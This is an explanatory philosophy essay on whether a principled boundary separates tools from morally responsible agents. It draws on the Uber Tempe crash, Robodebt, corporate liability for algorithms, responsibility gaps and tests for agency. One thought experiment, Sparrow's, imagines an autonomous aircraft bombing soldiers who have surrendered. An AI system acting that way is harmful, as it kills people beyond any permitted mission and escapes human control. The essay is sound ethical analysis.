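# Is there a principled boundary between tools and morally responsible agents?

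## What do "tool", "agent" and "responsible" mean?

Organisations use ledgers, databases and software to do more than their staff could do alone. When one of these tools causes harm, people customarily blame those who built it or put it to work, rather than the tool. Some newer software chooses its own steps towards a result and carries them out, so philosophers, lawyers and engineers have asked whether a machine could ever be responsible for its own conduct, and what that would require. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a consensus that AI systems still lack the kind of agency needed for moral or legal responsibility. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) agrees about existing systems but argues that a future one could have it.

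A tool adds to what a person or an organisation can do, and others answer for its effects. An agent acts towards goals. A responsible agent can also deserve praise or blame for what it does. A lion stalking a gazelle and a toddler who shares toys to keep a playmate are both agents, but neither deserves moral blame. There are therefore two boundaries to find, one around agents and a narrower one around responsible agents, and many agents fall outside the narrower one. An agent can also be somebody's tool. A sheepdog pursues goals, but the farmer answers for the damage it does.

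An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Calling a system an agent in this sense does not imply that it is morally responsible. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) points out that "autonomous" also has different meanings. Roboticists use it for a degree of independence from human control, while philosophers use it for the self-government that responsibility and personhood require. A responsible agent must be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat is autonomous only in the roboticists' sense, so it cannot be blamed for what it does.

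### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how many jobs the word "responsible" does with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, in spite of rumours that he was insane. The courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for many deaths. Porter and colleagues draw on Hart's analysis to separate four things that people may mean when they ask who is responsible for something an AI system did:

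- Causal responsibility is being a cause of what happened. Storms can have it as well as people. The test Porter and colleagues suggest is whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, so one event can have many causes and none of them need be the main one.
- Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to passengers.
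- Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm.
- Moral responsibility is the relation to an act that makes a party deserve praise or blame for it.

Moral responsibility requires more than causing something. According to Porter and colleagues, the party must also have been able in practice to choose otherwise (the control condition) and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). Most accounts share roughly these requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A party that meets them is the author of the act, and others may fairly ask it for its reasons. It deserves resentment or a demand for an apology only if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

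The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* isolates the knowledge condition with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it. They are still a responsible agent, because they are the kind of being that can deserve blame, even if they don't deserve it on this occasion. The boundary question is about what kinds of beings can deserve blame at all, while investigators and courts mostly deal with particular occasions.

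A party can be legally liable without being to blame. Johnson explains that under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defect in its product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, allows that one party can be responsible on another's behalf without having helped cause the harm. On either view, a court order to pay is poor evidence that the payer did anything morally wrong.

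Hart's own fourth kind was capacity responsibility: the ability to understand, reason and control one's behaviour, which the doctors found in the captain. Porter and colleagues leave it out because they take it for granted in people, but whether a machine could have it is in dispute. They exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because such systems "cannot choose not to act as they do", which is a premise of their framework rather than a conclusion. Other writers they cite exclude AI systems because the systems lack consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. A future machine might meet one of these objections without meeting the others.

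### One accident, several answers

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated driving system installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

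The NTSB also found that Uber's group contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent while the automation drove. The other contributing causes were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Everything on the board's list is a failing of a person or an organisation. The driving system appears in the probable cause only as something the operator should have watched. But it was plainly a cause too by the test that Porter and colleagues use, because it was steering.

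Fewer parties had duties than contributed to the crash. The operator had to watch the road, and the company had to supervise her and manage the risks of the trial. The driving system had a task in the sense that engineers had assigned it a function, but on Porter and colleagues' account it could not have a duty. Only the operator was held criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's group. Uber reportedly settled a civil lawsuit with the victim's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, but a settlement need not involve any admission of fault.

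Moral blame is harder to assign. Porter and colleagues accept that the operator was negligent, but they think it unfair that she alone carried criminal liability when the engineering failures were well documented. Someone else could agree with them about every cause and everything the court did, and still think she deserved most of the blame.

### Doing wrong and deserving blame

A person who does something morally wrong is usually to blame for it, but not always. Semler imagines a man called Kanav who is coerced into stealing a coworker's dog. Taking the dog was wrong, but Kanav is not to blame. Semler uses cases like this to distinguish two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent ("deontic" means concerning right, wrong and duty) can be the source of an action that others may properly judge right or wrong. A responsible moral agent can also be blameworthy for such an action.

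Older children are Semler's clearest example of the gap between acting wrongly and being fully responsible. When a child punches a classmate, the punch is wrong, but the child does not bear an adult's responsibility for it. A patch of ice that trips a pedestrian does nothing wrong because it does not act. A lion acts but has no moral concepts. A toddler who would stop sharing as soon as refusing brought more playtime also lacks them. Semler therefore requires a deontic moral agent to act intentionally, from beliefs, desires and intentions, and to grasp moral concepts. A responsible agent also needs moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, which is roughly the ability to recognise such reasons and act on them.

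Semler argues that adults are not just teaching a child when they call the child's punch "wrong", since people also say it of children they will never meet and of adults with severe cognitive impairments whom no lesson will change. This seems right as a description of how people talk. A harder objection is that Kanav's case may support a claim about single acts but not about kinds of agent. Kanav is an ordinary adult with an excuse, and perhaps only beings who are responsible in general can do wrong. Semler finds it implausible that a simpler capacity, for moral action, should depend on a more sophisticated one, for responsibility, even when the agent is not exercising the latter. An opponent can reply that calling responsibility the more sophisticated capacity already assumes that the two are separable.

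The distinction matters for machines because it leaves room for one that does genuine wrong without deserving blame. Writers on machine ethics often blur the point by using "moral agent" for something much weaker. Müller traces the looser usage to software engineering, where calling a program an "agent" raises no issue of responsibility or rights. The philosopher James Moor uses "ethical agent" in a similarly generous way. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), lists:

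- Ethical impact agents, whose behaviour has good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time counts, and so do the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
- Implicit ethical agents, which have safety or security built into their design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground.
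- Explicit ethical agents, which can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents, which make ethical judgements and also have features such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about things). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

A watch pursues no goals, so it is not an agent in the sense given earlier. Moor suggests that when a robot falls short of full ethical agency, people could hold it causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. He does not propose blaming it. His typology also makes consciousness part of the definition of a full ethical agent, but others dispute whether moral agency requires consciousness, and Semler argues that it does not.

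### The claims system

An invented case will help keep these distinctions clear. An insurer uses software to handle claims on household policies, and the software develops in five stages.

1. It applies fixed rules that staff wrote, for instance that a claim for a burst pipe must arrive within thirty days of the damage.
2. It adds a fraud score, a number that a statistical model works out from patterns in past claims. Nobody wrote those patterns down as rules.
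3. It reads the whole file and recommends a decision, which a clerk signs.
4. It becomes an AI agent. It requests documents, questions the claimant and settles claims up to a limit, say £2,000, without a signature.
5. It has a budget to spend on surveyors and repairs, a memory that lasts from one claim to the next, and permission to revise its own procedures.

Suppose that at each stage the system wrongly rejects a family's claim for a flooded kitchen. The insurer owes the money under the policy every time, so its liability hardly changes, but it becomes harder to find a person who meets the control and knowledge conditions. At stage 1, somebody wrote the faulty rule, and anyone can read it. At stage 3, a clerk signed the refusal, perhaps after a few seconds with the file. By stage 5, the software may be following a procedure it wrote itself last month, and no employee may have known of the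 change. The difficulty of finding a person who meets the conditions does not alone show that the software meets them.

The stages also mix changes in what the software can do with changes in what the insurer lets it do. The same program could run at stages 3 and 4, with the clerk's signature as the only difference. If responsibility depends on a system's capacities, removing the signature cannot make the program responsible, even if it changes the insurer's risks.

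### Three meanings of "boundary"

Someone who asks where on this scale a tool becomes a responsible agent may want an exact point, like the temperature at which pure water freezes at a given pressure. If such a point existed, one particular update would make the claims system capable of deserving blame.

A boundary may also be real without being sharp. A four-year-old and a forty-year-old differ in what they can fairly be held responsible for, but the change doesn't happen on any particular birthday. Semler accepts that marginal cases between the two kinds of moral agent will be vague, but denies that this vagueness eliminates the distinction.

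People may instead choose where to draw a line, as a legislature does when it sets the age of majority at eighteen and as the insurer does when it picks £2,000. Such a line can be sensible and can follow a real difference fairly closely, though a slightly different number would usually have worked as well.

A boundary between tools and morally responsible agents is principled if it follows a difference that matters for responsibility, even if its edge is blurred. Such a boundary could therefore exist even if nobody can name the exact update that turns a tool into a responsible agent. Anyone who claims that it exists must say what the difference is, and citing a statute or a company's rules is not enough.

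## Can an organisation stay responsible for what its systems do?

The simplest view is that information systems extend what an organisation can do without changing who is responsible for it. A merchant with a ledger can track more debts than anyone could remember, and nobody blames the ledger when the merchant cheats a customer. On this view, the claims system would also be a tool, however capable, at stage 5 as much as at stage 1.

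The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, accepts that information systems let people do things they otherwise couldn't, but warns that users' "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". A clerk with a fraud score can sort a thousand files in a morning without knowing why any of them scored badly. If a claimant asks her to justify a refusal, she can only repeat the number. Van den Hoven therefore gives users and IT professionals a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure they can carry out their other duties. A clerk who owes claimants reasons should object to a system that doesn't give her any.

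An organisation that wants to be responsible for what its software does, and not just liable for it, has to keep some control over the software and some knowledge of its behaviour. How much of each it keeps depends on what it hands over to the software along with the task.

### Where discretion goes

Information systems researchers long treated software as a passive tool that people use. *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (Baird and Maruping, 2021) proposes delegation as a better model for newer systems, which can start actions themselves and take on tasks with ambiguous requirements. Delegation can run both ways. At stage 4 the insurer hands small claims to the software, and the software may hand an unusual one back to a clerk. The paper describes such systems as accepting "responsibilities", but this is closer to having an assigned task than to deserving blame. A manager who delegates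 a job to a trainee still bears some of the blame if it goes wrong.

Delegating a task usually also transfers discretion, the freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this process in the Dutch student grants office. Officials once had enormous leeway. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice "they merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided applications without them,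 and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

The process for issuing speeding fines changed in the same way in 1990. Previously, a police officer stopped the driver and might give only a warning. Under the new system, cameras photographed licence plates and computers at a central agency turned the data into fines. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

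Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant before a computer could apply them. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

This has mixed effects on responsibility. A court can find, read and overturn a designer's choice, which is harder to do with an official's private views about cars and sewing. But different people now satisfy the control condition and the knowledge condition. The designer controls the rule but never meets the student, while the employee who hears the student's story on the telephone cannot change the rule.

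### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an organisation can do by automating a bad rule. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six months, when she had no work. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she wrongly appears to have earned a wage while on benefits and to owe money back.

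Mortgage Business reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that it took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while SBS put the amount taken at A$721 million. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

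A royal commission under Catherine Holmes then spent 303 hours in hearings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about legality. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. The public does not know whom Holmes recommended referring for civil and criminal prosecution, because those recommendations are in a sealed chapter. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints a passage in which Holmes wrote that the public service could become robust enough to prevent a repeat only if those in government wanted it to, "because culture is set from the top down".

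Robodebt fits easily with the view that software only extends an organisation. People chose the rule, and warnings reached people who could have stopped it but didn't. In the terms of the claims system, this was a stage 1 failure, and the automation mattered mainly because it let the department repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The view is harder to apply to software whose faults nobody chose or had warning of.

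### The extended corporate mind

Suppose a lender's software learns to turn down mortgage applicants in a racially discriminatory pattern that no employee intended or noticed. Many corporate offences require a state of mind, such as a purpose to discriminate, and courts usually look for it in an employee. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis explains in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that this search can fail because the algorithm is not an employee and has no mental states, and the people around it may all be innocent. Companies then have an incentive to automate before testing the technology properly, because misconduct by software costs them less than misconduct by staff.

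Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, proposes that the law should sometimes treat a company as if it knew what is on its servers and intended what its automated systems decided. The proposal draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a mind can include things outside the brain. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps useful information in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed a museum was at its address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Diamantis applies similar reasoning to companies. If a company would count as acting knowingly had its employees behaved in a certain pattern, it should also count as acting knowingly when its software behaves that way. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) adds formal measures of what a company knows, intended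 as evidence that a court could examine.

The analogy with Otto is weakest for software that learns. Otto accepted the entries in his notebook as true when he wrote them. Clark and Chalmers listed this past endorsement as a feature of the case, though they were unsure whether it was essential. Nobody at the lender endorsed the discriminatory pattern. It may be fairer to say that the lender relied on something it did not understand, which is a different failing from intending to discriminate.

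Diamantis does not need the analogy to be exact, because the aim is to decide how courts should treat companies. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) reaches a similar result without a theory of mind. It would make a company answer for any algorithm that it substantially controls and substantially benefits from, just as it would for an employee. Either rule would get the rejected applicants compensated. But a court can treat a lender "as if" it knew something without establishing that anyone deserves blame, and philosophers dispute whether a company can deserve it.

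### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which the search for someone to blame comes up empty. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is unjust to blame people for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use can come to behave in ways that its makers and operators could neither predict nor control.
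3. It is therefore unjust to blame the makers or operators for that behaviour.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. So when the behaviour causes harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

A harm that is nobody's fault does not always leave a responsibility gap. When lightning strikes a barn, nobody looks for a culprit. Matthias's cases are troubling because the machine seems to have done something that somebody ought to answer for. The argument applies much less well to software that stays fixed after training. If the insurer trains its fraud score once and then freezes it, staff can test it thoroughly before using it on claimants, whereas software at stage 5 may change its procedures after the tests.

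In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. The programmers could not predict or control the choice, and they may have warned the army that the weapon was unpredictable. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so Sparrow thinks that punishing it makes no sense. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for deaths like these, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias instead concluded that moral practice and the law would have to change to deal with the gap.

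### Negligence and risk

The first premise is plausible only if "enough control" doesn't require control over each thing the machine does. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict which child it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite one, and can use a lead. An insurer that lets untested software reject claims is in a similar position. Nobody there foresaw that the software would refuse a particular family's claim for a flooded kitchen, but somebody should have foreseen wrongful refusals and checked a sample. The insurer is to blame for its earlier decision to deploy the software. The NTSB found failings of this kind in supervision and risk assessment at Uber's group.

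Negligence covers many cases, but perhaps not all. Diamantis observes that algorithms that teach themselves to make decisions can cause harm even if every human involved is innocent. The insurer could have tested its system for two years, sampled its decisions every week and offered claimants an easy appeal, and the software might still have failed in a new way.

One could reply that the insurer is responsible for taking the risk, since it knew that it could not predict everything the software would do, went ahead, and kept the savings. This is a good reason to make the insurer pay the family, but a weaker reason to blame anyone. If the risk was unreasonable, the insurer was negligent after all. If the risk was reasonable, taking it was not wrong, just as a hospital does no wrong by vaccinating a million people knowing that a few will react badly. The hospital still owes those few people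 care, and the insurer still owes the family its money and an apology. Sparrow considers a similar reply about officers, who already accept the risk that a weapon may go astray, and finds it unfair to extend this to weapons that choose their own targets.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, and think people see one only because they mistakenly treat the software as an agent. In Sparrow's bombing case, they would ask whether the officer had a duty to prevent the attack, whether the manufacturer disclosed the danger, and whether politicians should have bought the weapon. Once those questions are answered, they think, no further question remains about who was responsible for "what the aircraft did". If a machine did become an agent, it could be held responsible itself, so there would still be no gap.

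This reply works only if every agent is a responsible agent, and lions and toddlers are agents that aren't responsible. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are neither fully under their commanders' control nor fully responsible for what they do. Semler's account also allows for agents that do wrong without deserving as much blame as an adult would. If a machine could be such an agent, it could commit a wrong when all the humans had behaved well, and nobody would be to blame. Software that only sorts and scores is not a serious candidate, so the reply seems right that any harm such software causes is an accident if everyone involved took proper care.

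### Tools are not neutral

The French sociologist Bruno Latour and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek reject the clean separation that all sides of this dispute make between people, who act, and the tools they act with. One of Latour's examples is the speed bump. Drivers who would ignore a sign about pedestrians slow down for the bump to protect their suspension, so it does a job that a police officer might otherwise have to do. Verbeek has written about ultrasound scans, which present a foetus as a possible patient and so give expectant parents decisions that their grandparents never faced. On this view, tools help shape what people want and decide, as well as what they can do.

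De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues apply this line of thought to digital systems in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*. They think the traditional picture of responsibility depends on a short, direct path from one person's intention to a result. But a post on X may sit almost unseen for years, until an algorithm spreads it in a new context and its author has to answer for something they never meant. De Vaujany and colleagues also point out that a murderer's knife may carry traces of the crime, but no connected record of who did what, where and when. Digital systems can produce such a record as they run, so software that blurs responsibility can also supply evidence for assigning it.

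The objection shows that blame doesn't simply stay with whoever signs. If the claims system puts a red fraud warning at the top of a file, a clerk will probably read the rest of the file differently. But that doesn't mean the warning shares the blame. A speed bump changes what drivers do, and nobody thinks it deserves praise. If anything, the influence of tools makes their designers more responsible, since somebody chose to add the warning and make it red. Verbeek draws a similar conclusion and asks designers to anticipate how their products will shape people's choices.

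### When does control become nominal?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think that public bodies can prevent gaps by design. Their worry is what they call "ethics sinks", in which people wrongly take a system to be answerable for a decision and so overlook that no human is answering for it. They don't think AI systems are simply tools, because newer ones serve many purposes and can obtain services from other systems without a person in between. They also deny that AI systems can be moral agents. Bureaucracies keep people in line through lasting aversions, for example to losing a job or going to jail, whereas an operator can delete whatever aversion a program has. Schmitz and Bryson compare AI instead to an organisation's "muscles, sinews, and ligaments", which add to its strength without setting its direction. They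 give three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The people at the end of those lines need real discretion as well as something to lose.
- Make sure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- Introduce AI only where it does not hinder the body from carrying out legislation faithfully or from providing long-term stability.

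The rule about verification causes most of the difficulty. Schmitz and Bryson argue that staff can check a system's work without understanding its mechanism. If it highlights the disputed points in two documents, a person can read the documents and see whether it got them right. This is persuasive where the right answer is available, but a fraud score is harder to check because an insurer that refuses a claim may never find out whether the claimant was honest. Schmitz and Bryson also acknowledge that many users trust AI outputs indiscriminately, so people who can check a system's work may not do so. They hope to show that a design that leaves nobody responsible is "evidently negligent", which would make the people who designed or bought the system responsible.

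Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, base a theory about companies on how much work it takes to check results. They distinguish the interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. Using an outside supplier's AI agent can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that a company can safely buy in a task if the results take little work to check and responsibility for them can pass to the supplier. Otherwise, the company should keep the evidence and sign-off itself. The insurer could buy in the task of reading the date on a plumber's invoice, but not the task of refusing a claim, because it has obligations to the family under the policy whoever runs the software.

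Hydari and Muzaffar support the theory with illustrations, not measurements, but they identify a practical way for a company to lose control. An employee can tell an AI agent in a sentence of plain English when to escalate a claim. That sentence is now company policy, although it may have no owner, version history or test record. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated burden of such instructions "rule debt". The company is still responsible for the agent's decisions, in that it must stand behind them, but it no longer has the controls to govern them.

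In the claims system, control over individual decisions can become nominal as early as stage 3. A clerk who signs after a few seconds with the file is in the same position as the Dutch grants officials of the early 1980s, and stage 4 may only remove a signature that already meant little. Control over the rules can last longer. At stage 2 nobody can read the learned patterns as rules, but staff can test the score on old claims and change the threshold for investigation. At stage 4 they can lower the £2,000 limit or check a sample of settlements. Control over the rules becomes nominal at stage 5 if the software rewrites its own procedures and nobody reviews the changes. An insurer that tests every revision on past claims, and gives someone the authority to reject it, may have more control at stage 5 than a careless insurer has at stage 3.

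Even the careless insurer can switch the system off. Once complaints start to arrive, that ability is enough to make its managers answerable for leaving the system on, as Australian officials were for continuing with Robodebt after 2016. It gives weaker grounds for holding them responsible before anyone has noticed a problem. It may also become harder to use over time, because the staff who once settled claims by hand will have left, and a shutdown would delay every waiting family's payment.

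## What separates an agent from a tool?

Appearance is a poor guide to whether something is an agent. Software that revises its own procedures and has money to spend looks less like a tool than a set of fixed rules does. But a thermostat also seems to act towards a goal when it keeps a room at 20°C, and most people would call it a tool. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter tests for agency. Several of these leave out minds and morality so that the same test can apply to a person, a company or a program.

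### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three conditions for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without responding directly to something outside it.
- Adaptability: the system's experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

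"Autonomy" here means even less than it does to roboticists. A pendulum has it, because it keeps swinging with nobody pushing. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, sorts some familiar things as they would appear in thirty seconds of video:

| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
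| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge processional cart) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The video's thirty-second length matters, because in a video lasting thousands of years the weather would visibly wear down the rock, and the rock would count as interactive. Floridi and Sanders use the term "level of abstraction" for the set of features that an observer tracks. A claimant might track the letters she sends to the insurer, the letters she gets back and the delay between them, while a programmer tracks the code and the contents of memory. On their view, we have to choose a level before we can say whether the claims system is an agent.

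### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Donald Michie, who described it in 1961, built it from 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face on its turn. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays that move.

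After the game, the operator adjusts every box that Menace used. If Menace lost, the operator leaves out the bead picked from the box. If it drew, the operator puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more. Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, and the operator picks red. The chance of red was 50%. Next time it will be 33% after a loss, 60% after a draw and 71% after a win. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

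Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see:

- Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that responds to its opponent and picks moves unpredictably. It is interactive and autonomous, but nothing shows that it learns, so it isn't an agent.
- Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve. It now meets all three conditions and is an agent.
- Someone who can also see inside the boxes and read the manual sees beads going in and out by a rule that never changes. Menace no longer counts as adaptable, so it isn't an agent after all.

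Floridi applies the same reasoning to software. Most users cannot read the code of the programs they run, so he thinks the level of abstraction that suits them is one at which a learning program is an agent. Oddly, this implies that if the insurer published the code of its claims system, the system would stop being an agent for anyone who read the code, even though it would settle claims exactly as before.

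Floridi denies that agency is a matter of taste, because people choose a level of abstraction for a reason and have to justify that reason. A claimant who can't see a system's code can reasonably use the letters it sends to predict what it will do, but her ignorance of the code doesn't justify holding the system itself responsible for its actions.

The verdict on the open boxes is also doubtful. A neuroscientist with a complete map of a child's brain might find that its connections change with experience according to fixed laws. By the same reasoning, the child would not be adaptable and so would not be an agent. Floridi doubts that mathematics can capture everything relevant about people, but a child's agency should not depend on whether he is right. It seems better to say that Menace does learn, and that the manual explains how. But then a pile of matchboxes passes the test, which suggests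 that Floridi and Sanders lost something important by leaving goals out of their conditions.

### Good and evil without blame

Floridi and Sanders also define moral agents, but they use the term for something much weaker than a responsible agent. They call an action moral if it can cause good or evil, and an agent moral if it can perform such actions. Floridi imagines watching two carers, H and W, on a hospital's security video. Both respond to a patient's condition, make decisions of their own and revise their methods based on past results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is software, and the viewer can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

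He judges such agents by a threshold. A formula turns what the observer can see into a number, and the agent is good as long as the number stays within a tolerance people have agreed on. For a spam filter, the number could be the percentage of emails it sorts wrongly. For the claims system, it could be the percentage of valid claims it refuses, with a tolerance of, say, 2%.

Floridi thinks it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. He calls an agent "accountable" for any good or evil it is the source of, and "responsible" only if it also had the right intentions. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. A rescue dog that finds a missing walker is a source of good, although the dog treats the search as a game. When software does harm, people can re-engineer it, just as they build higher banks to stop a river from flooding.

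Semler also separates doing wrong from deserving blame, but requires a wrongdoer to grasp moral concepts. Floridi's threshold does not require this, and it is hard to see what makes it moral. The insurer could apply the same 2% limit to its fixed rules at stage 1, which no one considers an agent. If managers then cut the tolerance to 1%, a system that wrongly refuses 1.5% of valid claims would go from good to evil without having changed. Floridi even says that a version of Menace sold as a computer game opponent behaves unethically if it still loses after a fair number of practice games. Such thresholds are useful quality standards. Moor's appeal to causal responsibility is enough for tracing a harm to the software and repairing the software.

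### The designer's view

Computer scientists soon objected that such systems appear autonomous only from the user's point of view. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, imagine a system whose behaviour is controlled by a table. If the program cannot modify the table, a user may see a machine making choices, but the designer sees it only following the table. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They add that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even for a system that can learn and rewrite its whole table.

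The argument works well for fixed tables, but it is less clear what it shows about software that rewrites itself. A farmer is responsible for what a sheepdog does, but the dog is still an agent, so the designer's continuing responsibility does not show that the software lacks agency. A designer also does not always see more than a user. The programmers who trained the fraud score can print every number in it and still not know why it marked down a particular family.

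*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) objects to the method itself. It denies that any level is the natural one, finds Floridi and Sanders's examples particularly problematic, and calls the level at which they identify moral agents too artificial and too simple. The thermostat shows how unstable the verdicts can be. Floridi's table lists it as adaptable, but a few pages later he describes a hospital thermostat that tracks the patients' condition as well as the temperature, and he classes that one as neither autonomous nor adaptable. The change of level may explain the difference, but then the verdict depends mostly on which level is chosen.

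### Changing what actions lead to

A causal test for goals might depend less on the observer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy were its actions to have different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation it can observe. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set them differently if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

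Kenton and colleagues work through the example of a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese by heading right is therefore

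0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it heads left. An experimenter can now swap the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. The experimenter could instead make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A clever mouse would then head left in order to slide right.

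In words, the test has four steps:

1. Change what the system's actions lead to, and let the system find out.
2. See whether its policy changes.
3. Cut its actions off from their effects, so that nothing it does makes any difference. An agent should stop adjusting its policy to the result, because adjusting no longer achieves anything.
4. To identify the goal, cut each result off from whatever follows it. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of cheese, the mouse would ignore the ice, which shows that position was only a means. It wants the cheese even when nothing further follows from getting it.

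Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always picks the best available policy, which real mice don't do. The procedure can also mistake two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot helping her, for one. A clerk and a claims system that both aim at accurate settlements might be hard to separate for the same reason.

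A thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from their makers. This fits the usual view of tools fairly well, since a tool's purpose usually belongs to somebody else.

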